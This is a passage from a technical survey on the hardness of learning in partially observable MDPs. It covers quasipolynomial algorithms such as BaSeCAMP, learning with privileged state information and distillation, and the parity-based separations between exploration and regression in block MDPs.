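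The mixture also reaches an underexplored state in the real POMDP. Apart from small errors, the model's predictions for a policy can differ from the POMDP's behavior only to the extent that the policy enters underexplored states. So the mixture either reaches s as predicted or enters another underexplored state at an earlier step. Line 7 shares each mixture with the earlier steps because a policy designed to explore step 15 may reach an underexplored state at step 8. Every later cover policy plays the new mixture with probability at least 1/(2H²S), so these policies continue to reach the state that the mixture found.

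### The guarantee, and what takes the place of optimism

For every γ-observable POMDP, BaSeCAMP returns an epsilon-suboptimal policy with probability at least 1 − p. Golowich and colleagues prove that its running time and its number of episodes are both at most

(OA)^(C·L) · log(1/p), where L = min{ log(HSO/(εγ))/γ⁴, log²(HSO/(εγ))/γ² }

and C is a constant. For fixed γ this is quasipolynomial, and under ETH even a planner that knows the POMDP can't be much faster. To choose L, the learner has to know a lower bound on γ in advance.

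OOM-UCB and OMLE search a set of POMDPs for the most favourable one. BaSeCAMP instead builds a single model per round by counting, and never estimates the hidden-state tables. While exploring, it ignores the POMDP's rewards and tries to reach every reachable state. The sink is pessimistic, because the model assigns no value to rare windows. All the optimisation takes place in an MDP with a finite table, where dynamic programming is enough.

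The explicit settings in the proof are far from practical. For the machine with 20 steps and the 10% target, N₀ would be about 10^41 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, even if a window of one step were enough. The learner would run that many episodes for each step in each round. The corresponding bound for OMLE is 1.6 × 10^8 episodes in total.

### The price in episodes

The gap between the two methods' bounds on the number of episodes widens as ε shrinks. With everything else fixed, OMLE's bound grows as 1/ε², while BaSeCAMP's grows as 1/ε to a power of order log(OA)/γ⁴. This exponent is higher for problems with more observations, more actions or a worse sensor.

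BaSeCAMP needs so many episodes because it learns about every window separately. The machine has about 60 million ten-step windows, and the learner estimates the distribution of the next observation for each window and action. Yet all these distributions follow from a few tables with 16 entries per step. OMLE, by Liu and colleagues, considers only models that come from such tables, so each episode is informative about many windows. But searching for the best model of that form requires the oracle.

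Golowich and colleagues think an algorithm could plausibly run in quasipolynomial time using only polynomially many episodes, but they leave the question open. The lower bound on planning time doesn't rule out such an algorithm, because it doesn't apply to the number of episodes. No later work appears to have settled the question for ordinary episodes, in which the learner never sees the hidden state.

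When the sensors are poor, with γ shrinking like one over a polynomial in O, polynomially many episodes are still enough to learn a near-optimal policy, but finding one takes exponential time, assuming ETH.

Golowich and colleagues explain why an existing MDP algorithm that tolerates some corrupted episodes gives no useful regret bound when it is run on the window process and the mismatch with the POMDP is counted as corruption. The regret of such algorithms includes a term C·Z·A, where C is the number of corrupted episodes and Z the number of states, and a lower bound shows that this term is unavoidable. With T episodes and a mismatch of ε, C is at least εT. Z is the number of windows, which is at least (OA)^log(1/ε) because a smaller mismatch requires a longer window. This number grows faster than 1/ε, so C·Z·A is larger than T for every choice of ε, which makes the regret bound vacuous.

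### Deterministic transitions and low-rank models

Before BaSeCAMP, theorists had efficient learning algorithms only for special cases, such as latent MDPs with two contexts and the POMDPs with deterministic transitions that Jin and colleagues handled without their oracle.

The algorithm for deterministic transitions also needs a weaker condition on the sensor than OOM-UCB does. Its guarantee depends on the smallest Euclidean distance between the observation distributions of two states, whereas OOM-UCB's depends on the smallest singular value of the emission matrix. For the earlier three-state sensor that shows red or green, the smallest singular value is 0, so OOM-UCB has no guarantee, but the smallest distance is 0.71. A condition on pairs of states is too weak when transitions are random, but it is enough here because the agent never has to distinguish beliefs spread over several states.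 The learner still has to explore deliberately, since a combination lock also has deterministic transitions.

*Provably Efficient Representation Learning with Tractable Planning in Low-Rank POMDP* (2023) concerns POMDPs with very many states, whose transition probabilities depend on a small number of unknown features. Its algorithm needs no planning oracle, but it assumes a subroutine that fits the features to data by supervised learning. This is a milder assumption than a planning oracle, and practitioners have good heuristics for the fitting, but the subroutine is still an oracle in the strict sense.

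### Window learning for processes that forget

Several papers since 2025 also treat windows as states, but assume that the process forgets its past quickly and that simple policies explore it well. In a particularly simple algorithm from *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026), the agent acts at random in one long run and counts which observation follows each window and action. It then solves the estimated window process by value iteration, a form of dynamic programming for discounted rewards.

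They assume that every action leads from every state to every state with probability at least τ, and that every state produces every observation with probability at least ζ. Random actions then eventually produce every window, so the agent needs no policy cover. The assumption also makes beliefs contract, which means that after any action and observation, the distance between two beliefs is at most 1 − r times what it was, where r = S·τ·ζ.

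Successive windows overlap and depend on the same hidden state, so the usual bounds for independent samples don't apply. Jordan and Kamgarpour use a bound for hidden Markov chains that forget their starting state. For a fixed window length, the run they need grows as 1/ε², as in a fully observable MDP, until the error reaches a floor that only a longer window can lower. Earlier analyses of window learning gave 1/ε⁴. When they lengthen the window along with the target, the run grows as

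(1/ε)^(2+η), where η = 2·log(A/ζ) / log(1/(1 − r))

The extra exponent η can be very large. The experiment tested the algorithm on a problem called Probe, with two hidden states that switch with probability 0.05 at each step. One action reveals the state with probability 0.95, and the other two are bets on which state it is. Here τ is 0.05 and ζ is 0.025, so r is only 0.0025 and η is about 3,800. The theorem limits the error in a single probability to less than 1 only if the window is at least 278 steps long. The experiment used windows of one to five steps. As expected, the learned policies approached the best value for their window length as the run grew longer, and that best value rose with the window length. The theorem doesn't explain these results, because its guarantee is vacuous for such short windows.

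Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, improve a policy while the agent is running it. Their learner estimates the value of each window and action by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the reward plus the next prediction. It then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates and repeats the process. To avoid a table with one entry per window, it represents the estimates as weighted sums of given features. After T steps its regret is at most

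T · (window error + feature error) + O(T^(3/4) log T)

The average shortfall therefore falls to a floor that more data can't lower. A longer window reduces the window error exponentially, and better features reduce the rest of the floor.

Anjarlekar and colleagues assume uniform filter stability, which means that every observation brings any two beliefs closer by a fixed factor. The machine violates this assumption, since an alarm during an inspection moves beliefs of 0.10 and 0.50 further apart, to 0.39 and 0.85. BaSeCAMP only needs beliefs to contract on average. The stricter assumption is common in recent work. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses it for agents that must also keep a cost below a limit, and shows that some window policy nearly matches the reward and cost of any policy that uses the full history. *Finite-Time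 Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) replaces the features with neural networks and assumes a pointwise form of the same stability.

Kara (2025), in *Learning POMDPs with Linear Function Approximation and Finite Memory*, measures forgetting on average over episodes, which is less strict. But the analysis also needs the combined process of windows, states and actions to converge quickly to a long-run distribution. Kara shows that this happens if the policy keeps some randomness in its actions and all state-action pairs share part of their next-state distribution. Inspecting the machine breaks the second requirement. With general features, Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best policy directly, also needs the exploration policy to be close to the policy the agent is trying to learn. This is hard to arrange when the best actions are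 still unknown. Kara relaxes this condition when the features group windows into cells, or when costs and dynamics are exactly linear in the features.

These assumptions cover different problems from BaSeCAMP's. The last two rows of the table are about the machine from the earlier example, which a supervisor replaces with probability 0.6 at every step, when half the machines in the warehouse are broken.

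| Problem | BaSeCAMP | Jin and colleagues, deterministic case | Jordan and Kamgarpour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with the 85% accurate sensor | Yes | No, it breaks at random | No, inspecting never changes the state |
| Combination lock with a sensor that shows the state half the time | Yes | Yes | No, a wrong action is final |
| Machine with random replacement, 85% accurate sensor | Yes | No | Yes |
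| Machine with random replacement, sensor that guesses at random | No, γ is 0 | No | Yes |

For the machine with replacement, the exponent 2+η in the bound by Jordan and Kamgarpour is about 66 with the good sensor and about 12 with the sensor that guesses at random. The bound improves as the sensor gets worse because it relies on the random replacements to erase the past, and a noisy reading does little to undo that. The bound doesn't use the information a reading gives about the current state, which BaSeCAMP depends on.

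## Does seeing the hidden state during training remove the hardness?

Engineers often train robots in a simulator, which has to track the true state to run. They can therefore show the learner that state during training, even if the finished policy will have only camera images. Researchers call this extra input privileged information. It can greatly reduce the number of episodes a learner needs, but it can't make the computation easy in the worst case.

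As with learning from observations alone, a planner can simulate the training episodes, including the hidden states, so an efficient privileged learner would give an efficient planner. In the formula game, a learner that sees the hidden clause after each episode soon knows all the clauses. But a planner knows them from the start, and the hard part is finding settings that satisfy them all at once.

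### States revealed after the episode

Seeing the hidden states during training lets the learner identify the model. In the combination lock, a learner that sees the states knows at which step it left the good state. Each failed episode rules out one action at one step, so with 4 actions and 20 steps the learner opens the lock within 58 episodes. Without the states, it may have to try about 3 × 10^11 action sequences.

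*Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) extended this to every POMDP with finitely many states and observations. In its setting, the agent acts on observations alone, and the environment reveals the states when the episode is over. This also happens outside simulators. For example, a data centre's scheduler assigns jobs to servers before their run times are known, and the run times become known when the jobs finish.

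Their algorithm, HOP-B, repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the transition and observation probabilities by counting, which is possible because the states are now in the data.
2. Add a bonus to the reward of states and actions that the agent has rarely visited. The bonus shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits.
3. Call a planning oracle on the estimated POMDP with these larger rewards, and run the resulting policy for an episode.

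The number of episodes needed is of order

(S·O·H⁵ + S·A·H⁴) / ε²

when each step's reward is at most 1. Unlike the bounds for OOM-UCB and OMLE, this one doesn't contain α, so it is the same for a perfect sensor and for one that guesses at random. Lee and colleagues also proved that every algorithm needs on the order of S·O/ε² episodes in the worst case. Their hard example consists of many small problems in which each observation points only slightly towards one of two states, and the learner has to find out which way each one points. The lower bound holds even if the learner sees the state during the episode, so in the worst case a simulator that shows states immediately has no statistical advantage over one that shows them afterwards.

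HOP-B still calls an exact planning oracle, which is PSPACE-hard to implement. This oracle is weaker than the optimistic oracle in OOM-UCB because it plans for one POMDP at a time. For very large state spaces, however, Lee and colleagues use a second algorithm, HOP-V, which requires an optimistic planning oracle. *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) studies a related setting in which the learner afterwards receives extra observations instead of the states.

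The quasipolynomial-time planner by Golowich and colleagues may not work as the planning oracle in HOP-B, even when the POMDP is γ-observable, as Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*. The oracle plans in the estimated POMDP, where the observation probabilities of rarely visited states can be badly wrong. The estimated POMDP may therefore not be observable even if the true one is, and then the planner's guarantee no longer applies.

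### Expert distillation

Practitioners don't usually call a planner at all. They mostly use one of two schemes, and Cai and colleagues gave the first systematic theory of both. The first is expert distillation, also called teacher-student learning:

1. Train an expert that sees the state. This is an ordinary MDP problem, for which good algorithms exist.
2. Run episodes in the simulator. At each step, record what the student would have observed and the action that the expert chooses in the true state.
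3. Fit a student policy that predicts the expert's action from the observations.

In behaviour cloning, the expert acts during step 2. In DAgger, a widely used alternative, the student acts and the expert only labels each step with the action it would have taken. The student can then learn to recover from its own mistakes.

A student with unlimited data ends up averaging the expert's actions over its belief:

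π(a | history) = Σ_s b(s) · π_expert(a | s)

This can go badly wrong when information is valuable. Suppose the machine has two steps left. An expert that sees its condition runs a healthy machine and repairs a broken one. It never inspects, because it has nothing to find out. An operator who has just heard an alarm, and puts the probability of a fault at 0.39, copies the expert by running the machine with probability 0.61 and repairing it with probability 0.39. Even with perfect play on the last step, this is worth

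0.61 × (−0.28) + 0.39 × 0.20 ≈ −0.09

Inspecting is worth 0.35, and leaving the machine idle for both steps is worth 0. More data doesn't help, because the expert never inspects at this point and so gives the student no example to copy.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) named this difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. To address it, the method trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation. Where that policy can't reproduce the teacher's actions, the student relies more on rewards and less on imitation.

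Distillation can also fail when there is no information to gather. Cai and colleagues give an example with one step, two states and two actions. The first action earns 1 in state 1, the second earns 0.01 in state 2, and the other combinations earn nothing. A sensor with γ = 0.5 leaves the two states equally likely after its more common reading. The best response to that reading is always the first action, but the student picks each action half the time, because the expert chooses a different action in each state. The student earns about 0.17 on average, half of the 0.34 that the best policy earns. Imitation gives the expert's two choices equal weight, although one earns a hundred times as much as the other.

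DAgger can even do worse than behaviour cloning, as *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) explains. Suppose a reward lies behind one of two doors, ten steps to the left or ten to the right, and only the expert knows which. A cloned student that remembers its own actions picks a direction at random and keeps going, because the expert never turned back. It reaches a door in ten steps and finds out whether it chose correctly. Under DAgger, the expert labels the same student history "left" in some episodes and "right" in others. The student therefore learns to pick a random direction at every step, and this random walk takes 100 steps on average to reach either door. The paper's method uses the student's episodes only as context and imitates the expert in the states that the expert visits.

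### When the history determines the state

Distillation works if the full history of actions and observations determines the state with certainty, since there are then no other possible states to average over. Cai and colleagues call this the deterministic filter condition. It covers POMDPs with deterministic transitions and a fixed start, and block MDPs, where each observation can come from only one state. It also covers exact window decodability, under which the last L actions and observations determine the state, even if L is large and unknown to the learner.

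Under this condition the student only needs a decoder, which works out the current state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. The learner builds the decoder by running the expert and recording the current state for each such combination in a table. When it acts, the student updates its decoded state at every step and plays the expert's action for that state. Its expected return is below the expert's by at most H times the probability that the decoder makes a mistake during the episode.

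Both the computing time and the number of episodes are polynomial. For a problem of the machine's size that met the condition, about 40,000 episodes would bring the gap between the student's value and the expert's to at most 10% of the largest possible total reward, with 99% probability. Learning without the states can take on the order of A^L episodes under exact window decodability, or about 10^12 for 4 actions and a window of 20. The worst-case argument doesn't rule out this speed because planning is easy in these POMDPs, where a planner can solve the MDP and keep track of the state.

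### Asymmetric actor-critic

The second scheme trains two functions together. The actor is the policy, which sees only the history. The critic predicts the reward still to come and also sees the state. The method repeats these steps:

1. Run the actor for some episodes in the simulator and record the states along with everything else.
2. Update the critic's estimates of how much reward follows each action.
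3. Change the actor so that it plays actions with high estimates more often.

After training, the engineer discards the critic and deploys the actor. Because the actor learns from rewards instead of copying an expert, it can learn to inspect the machine.

The critic must see the history as well as the state. In the one-step example, suppose the second action now earns 0.9 in state 2, and the actor plays the first action after the common reading and the second after the other. A critic that sees only the state gives state 1 a value of 1 and state 2 a value of 0.45, since the actor chooses correctly in state 2 half the time. Averaging these values over the belief after the common reading gives 0.725, but the true value is 0.5, because the actor is always wrong in state 2 after that reading. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that a critic can use any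 signal that depends on the state, not just the full state, without biasing the actor's updates, and proposes tests for choosing the most useful signals.

Giving the critic the hidden state helps when the actor's memory is short. Such an actor can't distinguish some situations that have different values, and a critic with the same memory learns a blurred estimate for them. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) compares error bounds for critics with and without the state and finds that seeing the state eliminates the terms caused by this blurring. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) calculates the effect exactly in a simple model. In that model, the blurred estimates shift the policy that training settles on, and a critic with the full state removes the shift completely.

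None of this bounds the number of episodes. Cai and colleagues found that, under ETH or a somewhat weaker assumption about 3SAT, the standard method needs more than polynomially many episodes even for γ-observable POMDPs. Under either assumption, its total computing time must be more than polynomial, and that time is roughly proportional to the number of episodes because the method computes only on the histories it has just sampled.

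Their own algorithm does more computing per episode. It first learns beliefs:

1. For each state and step, train a policy that sees the state to reach that state at that step.
2. Run these policies and count the transitions and observations.
3. Delete the states that even these policies rarely reach, and redirect their probability to the others. The model that remains is accurate in every state, so it stays observable.
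4. Compute from this model an approximate belief b′(w) for each window w of the last L actions and observations.

The actor then updates every possible window at once, whether or not it has come up in an episode:

π_new(a | w) ∝ π_old(a | w) · exp( η · Σ_s b′(w)(s) · Q(w, s, a) )

Here Q is the critic's estimate, with a bonus for rarely visited states, and η is the step size. For γ-observable POMDPs, the algorithm finds an ε-suboptimal policy with polynomially many episodes, in time that grows like (OA)^L, where L is of order log(SH/ε)/γ⁴. BaSeCAMP, which learns without seeing the hidden states, needs quasipolynomially many episodes.

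The table compares the episode counts from the proofs for a problem of the machine's size, with 20 steps and a target within 10% of the largest possible reward. The counts omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | States in training | Oracle | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOP-B | Yes | Exact planning | 3.4 × 10^6 |
| OMLE | No | Optimistic planning | 1.6 × 10^8 |
| Cai and colleagues, belief learning alone | Yes | None | 7.5 × 10^12 |
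| BaSeCAMP | No | None | More than 10^41 |

Cai and colleagues tested tiny problems, with two or three states and at most ten steps. Distillation did best on problems that met the deterministic filter condition. On one ten-step problem, for example, it earned 7.26, compared with 6.41 for standard asymmetric actor-critic, but with standard deviations of 0.68 and 0.91, the difference is suggestive at best.

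### When the observations nearly reveal the state

Real robots fall between these cases, because their cameras show most of the state but not all of it. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied when distillation beats ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) applied to the last few observations. They argue that the answer depends on two properties.

Distillation depends on approximate decodability. The decodability error at a step is the average of 1 − max_s b(s), the probability that the best guess of the state from the full history is wrong. After the machine's first run it is 0.10, because the best guess is "healthy" whatever the sensor shows. (The ρ-decodability of Dobson and colleagues is much weaker and requires only that a guess from the current observation is right some of the time.) RL on a short window depends on belief contraction, meaning that the window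 gives nearly the same belief as the full history, though that belief may still be very uncertain. For example, if a supervisor replaced the machine with a random one at every step, old observations would be irrelevant and a short window would lose nothing, but the machine's condition would still be uncertain.

Song and colleagues compare the two in a model called the δ-perturbed block MDP. At each step, the observation identifies the state with probability 1 − δ, and with probability δ it comes from an arbitrary distribution. They prove that the error of a window of L steps is at most

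2 · √S · (8δ)^(L/2)

on average. For a two-state machine with a sensor that is wrong 1% of the time, a window of six steps is enough for the usual 20-step example, where the general theorem by Golowich and colleagues asks for trillions. The bound says nothing once δ reaches 1/8, so it doesn't cover the machine's 85% accurate sensor.

Contraction holds for any transitions, but decodability depends on them. If the transitions are deterministic, each observation adds to what the agent knows and the transitions add no uncertainty, so the decodability errors over all steps sum to a constant times δ, however long the episode. If the total reward is at most 1, a student with a window of L steps then loses at most O(δ) + 2H·√S·(8δ)^(L/2), which nearly matches the result proved for RL.

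If the transitions are random, the errors can accumulate. Suppose the state is drawn afresh at every step and the expert plays a different action in each state. Past observations are then useless, so with δ = 0.01 the student misreads the state at least once in about 63% of 100-step episodes, however long its window. This shows only that a student can't copy the expert. The best policy based on observations can't either, so the result doesn't prove that RL gets more reward.

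The case for RL therefore rests mainly on experiments. Song and colleagues used three simulated tasks in which the policy sees images and has to make a two-legged walker run, a dog walk or a humanoid walk. They first tested whether the images determine the state by training networks on 2,000 expert episodes to predict it from the last one to five images. The errors were largest at the start of an episode. The networks predicted joint angles well, with a normalised squared error of 0.006 for the left elbow, but predicted limb speeds poorly, with an error of 0.82 for the left ankle. Guessing the average would give an error of about 1. Song and colleagues caution that the networks' own limits may explain part of the error.

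They then trained policies on the last three images and repeated each run five times. Without added noise, DAgger reached the highest reward on all three tasks and did so faster than RL. Behaviour cloning did about as well on the walker but worse on the dog and the humanoid, and its losses grew strongly as they lengthened the episodes from 50 to 450 steps.

Next they made the transitions random by adding noise to every action of the dog and the humanoid, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In general, the more noise they added, the larger RL's advantage over DAgger became. DAgger performed the same with windows of two, three and four images, while RL sometimes improved with more images but took longer to train.

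This pattern fits the theory, but a more direct check gave the theory less support. Song and colleagues estimated belief contraction by comparing networks that saw two to five images with one that saw ten. The dog task had the largest estimated error of the three, yet RL came closest to optimal on it.

The results favour distillation when the dynamics are nearly deterministic and the observations nearly reveal the state, and RL when the dynamics are noisy and computing time is plentiful. The comparison leaves out tasks where the agent has to act to get information, for example by inspecting the machine.

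### Teachers that a student can follow

The expert that performs best in the target environment isn't always the best one to distill. Song and colleagues trained experts under noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5 and distilled each of them in an environment with noise 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise produced better students than the expert trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. A likely reason is that noise makes an expert act similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses those states does less badly. The benefit disappeared when the target environment had no noise.

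*RAIL* (2026) changes the teacher more directly, by letting it act only on a representation that the student can also recover from its own observations. This addresses mismatches like the one in a grid world from *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), where the teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells and the student sees only the three in front of it. The teacher's fastest route never involves turning, but a student that doesn't turn walks into obstacles it can't see.

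The same gap appears when a language model learns from a copy of itself. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave the teacher copy a reference solution that the student couldn't see. Starting from failed attempts by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the teacher reached the correct answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. The student can learn only the teacher's average behaviour over the references the teacher might have seen, so training on the cases where the teacher's advantage is largest can make the student less certain.

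Distillation takes little computation because the teacher solves an MDP. Restricting the teacher's view to match the student's more closely brings the teacher's training closer to learning in the POMDP, with the same hardness.

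## What stays hard when planning is easy?

In some POMDPs, planning takes polynomial time when the model is known, but a learner that doesn't know the model may still need an infeasible amount of computation to find a good policy. Theorists usually study this gap in block MDPs, where each observation can come from only one hidden state but there are too many observations to list.

Suppose a camera takes black-and-white pictures of the machine, 100 by 100 pixels, and every picture shows clearly whether the machine is healthy or broken. Then γ is 1, its highest possible value, and an operator who has the right decoder only has to solve an MDP with two states.

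But there are 2^10,000 possible pictures. BaSeCAMP learns by counting observations, and it would never see the same picture twice. The learner has to generalise from pictures it has seen to new ones. Theorists therefore give it a class Φ of candidate decoders, such as all neural networks of a certain size, and assume that the true decoder is one of them.

The number of episodes needed is then polynomial in S, A, H and log|Φ|, and doesn't depend on the number of pictures. For networks with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, log|Φ| is only about 5,500. But without further assumptions about Φ, the known algorithms need computing time polynomial in |Φ| itself, which is 2^8,000 here.

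### Learning parity with noise

Decoders can be hard to learn when noise obscures a simple rule. The standard example is learning parity with noise, where the rule depends on a secret list of n bits. Each sample consists of a random list u of n bits and a label. The correct label is 0 if u has an even number of 1s in the positions where the secret has a 1, and 1 if that number is odd. Noise then flips some of the labels.

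Take the secret 101 and three samples:

| u | Correct label | Label after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| 010 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |

With the correct labels, the first row shows that the secret's middle bit is 0. The second row then shows that the last bit is 1, and the third shows that the first bit is 1. With one flipped label, the same reasoning gives 100 instead of 101.

Without noise, this method works for any n. It is Gaussian elimination, which takes on the order of mn² operations for m samples, as *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) notes. With noise it fails because it adds samples together, and the errors accumulate. If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, the sum of two labels is wrong with probability 0.18, and the sum of fifty with probability 0.49999. In general, adding labels with error rates 1/2 − δ₁ and 1/2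 − δ₂ gives an error rate of

1/2 − 2δ₁δ₂

A computer can instead try every secret and keep the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. For n = 100 and an error rate of 0.1, about 4,000 samples are enough to identify the secret with 99% probability, but there are about 10^30 secrets to try. The best known algorithm, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes time 2^(O(n/log n)) for a fixed error rate. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

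The problem appeared in work on hidden states well before block MDPs. In 2005, Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch proved that learning general hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions, is at least as hard as learning parity with noise. For example, a process can show the bits of u one at a time while its hidden state keeps a running parity, and then show the noisy label. This takes four states per step, so a 100-bit secret needs only about 400 states and two observations. If an agent is rewarded for guessing the label, planning is trivial when it knows the secret, because it can work out the parity as the bits arrive. Without the secret, guessing clearly better than chance requires solving the parity problem. Unlike in a block MDP, γ is 0 here, because the bits reveal nothing about the running parity.

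### Exploring without labels

If no algorithm can learn the decoders in Φ from labelled examples, none can learn a good policy for every block MDP with those decoders. But engineers routinely train networks to label images, so this hardness comes from a step that usually works in practice. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore asked, in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, whether reinforcement learning is harder than this prediction problem.

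Their prediction problem is regression. The learner gets pairs (x, y), where x is an observation and y is 0 or 1. The probability that y = 1 is f(φ\*(x)), so it depends only on the hidden state that the true decoder φ\* finds in x. For example, y could record whether the next run spoils the material. The learner has to find a predictor R with

average of (R(x) − f(φ\*(x)))² ≤ ε

The reinforcement learning problem is reward-free exploration, which means finding a policy cover for the hidden states. Golowich and colleagues compare the two problems in a small game:

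1. The world tosses a fair coin to choose a hidden bit b.
2. The agent sees a random list u, the parity of u under a secret plus b plus an error, and an encrypted copy of b. All sums are modulo 2, and the error is 1 with probability 1/2 − δ.
3. The agent picks a bit a, and the hidden bit becomes b + a. The agent then sees a new observation of the same kind.

Anyone who knows the secret can decrypt b, so this is a block MDP. To reach state 0 every time, the agent must play a = b, so it has to read b from the observation.

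A regression learner can use its labels to cancel the bit b in the noisy parity. If a label agrees with b with probability 1/2 + ε, adding it to the noisy parity leaves an ordinary parity sample with error rate 1/2 − 2δε. (If the labels are almost independent of b, a constant prediction is good enough.) An explorer has no labels, only two observations that depend on the same b. Adding their noisy parities and its own action also cancels b, but leaves an error rate of 1/2 − 2δ². For δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.25, the error rates are 0.495 for the regression learner and 0.4998 for the explorer. Distinguishing the resulting parity bits from coin tosses takes on the order of 40,000 samples in the first case and 25 million in the second.

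The proof shows that an explorer can't avoid the noisier problem by doing something cleverer than adding. Suppose we have a parity sample (u, y) with error rate 1/2 − 2δ², and we draw a random list u′ and a random bit y′. The samples (u′, y′) and (u′ + u, y′ + y) have the same distribution as the parity parts of two observations with the same hidden bit. We can then add the agent's action to the second label to get a correct next observation without knowing the hidden state. A computer can therefore simulate the whole environment from noisier parity samples, with a similar method supplying the encrypted bits. If the explorer finds a policy that reaches state 0, that policy's actions serve as labels, and an algorithm for the easier problem can use them to recover the secret.

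The usual definition of a policy cover is less strict, and random actions satisfy it in this game because they reach each state half the time. The full proof therefore uses a longer game, in which each step has a new hidden bit and the state is the number of bits the agent has guessed correctly. With 20 steps, random guesses are all correct about once in a million episodes, while an agent that can read the observations gets every bit right.

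Golowich and colleagues conclude that for every constant C there are block MDPs in which exploration takes at least (H·A·S·log|Φ|)^C times as long as regression. They assume that the time to solve the parity problem grows faster than any power of 1/δ when δ is extremely small. This assumption is plausible because if exploration were about as easy as regression, an algorithm for error rate 1/2 − δ would yield one for about 1/2 − δ² that takes only modestly more time. Repeating that step would produce an algorithm faster than the best one known. The regression problem in the theorem is restricted to observations from a single step of one of the block MDPs.

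### When a regression oracle is no help

A learner with a regression oracle still has to construct the labels. This is easy in a combination lock with image observations. The learner plays a random first action and labels the next image with that action. Right and wrong actions lead to different states, so the oracle learns to tell their images apart. The learner can then open the lock step by step. The same idea works in every block MDP with deterministic transitions. Regression is also enough when episodes have only one step, or when the learner already has data that cover all the hidden states.

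This method fails on the counting game. Every fixed sequence of actions gives the same distribution over hidden states, so the learner's own actions are useless as labels. Golowich and colleagues prove that when the observations are scrambled well enough, no efficient learner can construct useful labels in any other way. The best prediction is always close to a constant, so a program that returns constants could replace the oracle. Any learner then needs either exponential time or an oracle with exponentially small error, even if it only has to maximise a given reward. This result assumes strong pseudorandom permutations, which are keyed scrambling functions that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from random ones.

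The lock with pictures and the counting game are both intractable without an oracle, because both require learning the decoder, so a plain hardness result would not distinguish them. A powerful enough oracle makes both easy, but a regression oracle solves only the lock. This shows that the counting game's extra difficulty comes from exploration.

*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) proves an NP-hardness result for fully observed problems, but worst-case theorems like this one show only that some instances are hard. The parity problem is believed to be hard for a randomly chosen secret, in which case typical members of the family would be hard too.

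These families are artificial, since a camera doesn't encrypt the machine's condition. They rule out a general method for turning exploration into regression, but a method that relies on the structure of real images could still work.

### Predicting from two observations

Other algorithms for block MDPs used stronger oracles, and almost every new algorithm came with its own. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, looked for the weakest one that works. They call the regression problem above one-context regression. In two-context regression, the data are triples (x₁, x₂, y), and the probability that y = 1 depends on two hidden states:

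Pr(y = 1 | x₁, x₂) = f(φ\*(x₁), φ\*(x₂))

They proved that an oracle for this problem is enough for reward-free exploration in block MDPs. Their algorithm builds a policy cover one step at a time:

1. For each action, collect pairs of consecutive observations and label them 1. Make fake pairs by taking the second observation from a different episode, and label them 0.
2. Use the oracle to estimate the probability that a given pair is real.
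3. Group next observations that get the same estimates when paired with a set of earlier observations.
4. For each group, train a policy to reach it.

Suppose the action is to run the machine, and half the fake pairs end with a broken machine. The probability that a pair is real is T(s′ | s, a) / (T(s′ | s, a) + 0.5), which gives these values:

| Earlier picture | Next picture healthy | Next picture broken |
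|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Broken | 0 | 0.67 |

The learner can sort the pictures without ever seeing the labels "healthy" and "broken". All pictures of a broken machine score 0.17 and 0.67 against the two kinds of earlier picture, and all pictures of a healthy one score 0.64 and 0.

Rohatgi and Foster show that two-context regression is also necessary, because an exploration algorithm can be used to solve any such regression problem. In their two-step game, the agent sees x₁ and guesses a value a between 0 and 1 for y. It then sees x₂ with probability 1 − (a − y)² and a "fail" state otherwise. A policy that reaches a hidden state s as often as possible must guess y accurately whenever x₂ comes from s, and the policy cover contains such a policy for every s. One-context regression then estimates how well each policy does for each x₂, and the final predictor uses the best policy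 for the given x₂.

An oracle is called minimal if it is both necessary and sufficient. The necessity proof requires two special states that the agent always recognises, and the strictest form of exploration, in which some policy reaches each state almost as often as possible. Whether a weaker oracle is enough for an agent that only needs to maximise a given reward is an open question. The theory also requires observations that always identify the state, so it doesn't cover the perturbed block MDP, where observations sometimes indicate the wrong state.

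### Going back to an earlier state

One-context regression is enough if the agent can return to any observation it has seen and try a different action, as it can with a simulator that saves and reloads its state. In the game with the hidden bit, the explorer can go back to the same first observation many times. The bit b is the same each time, so action 0 always leads to one state and action 1 to the other. The action is therefore a perfect label, up to swapping the names of the states. For δ = 0.01, the error rate of the resulting parity samples drops from 0.4998 to 0.49.

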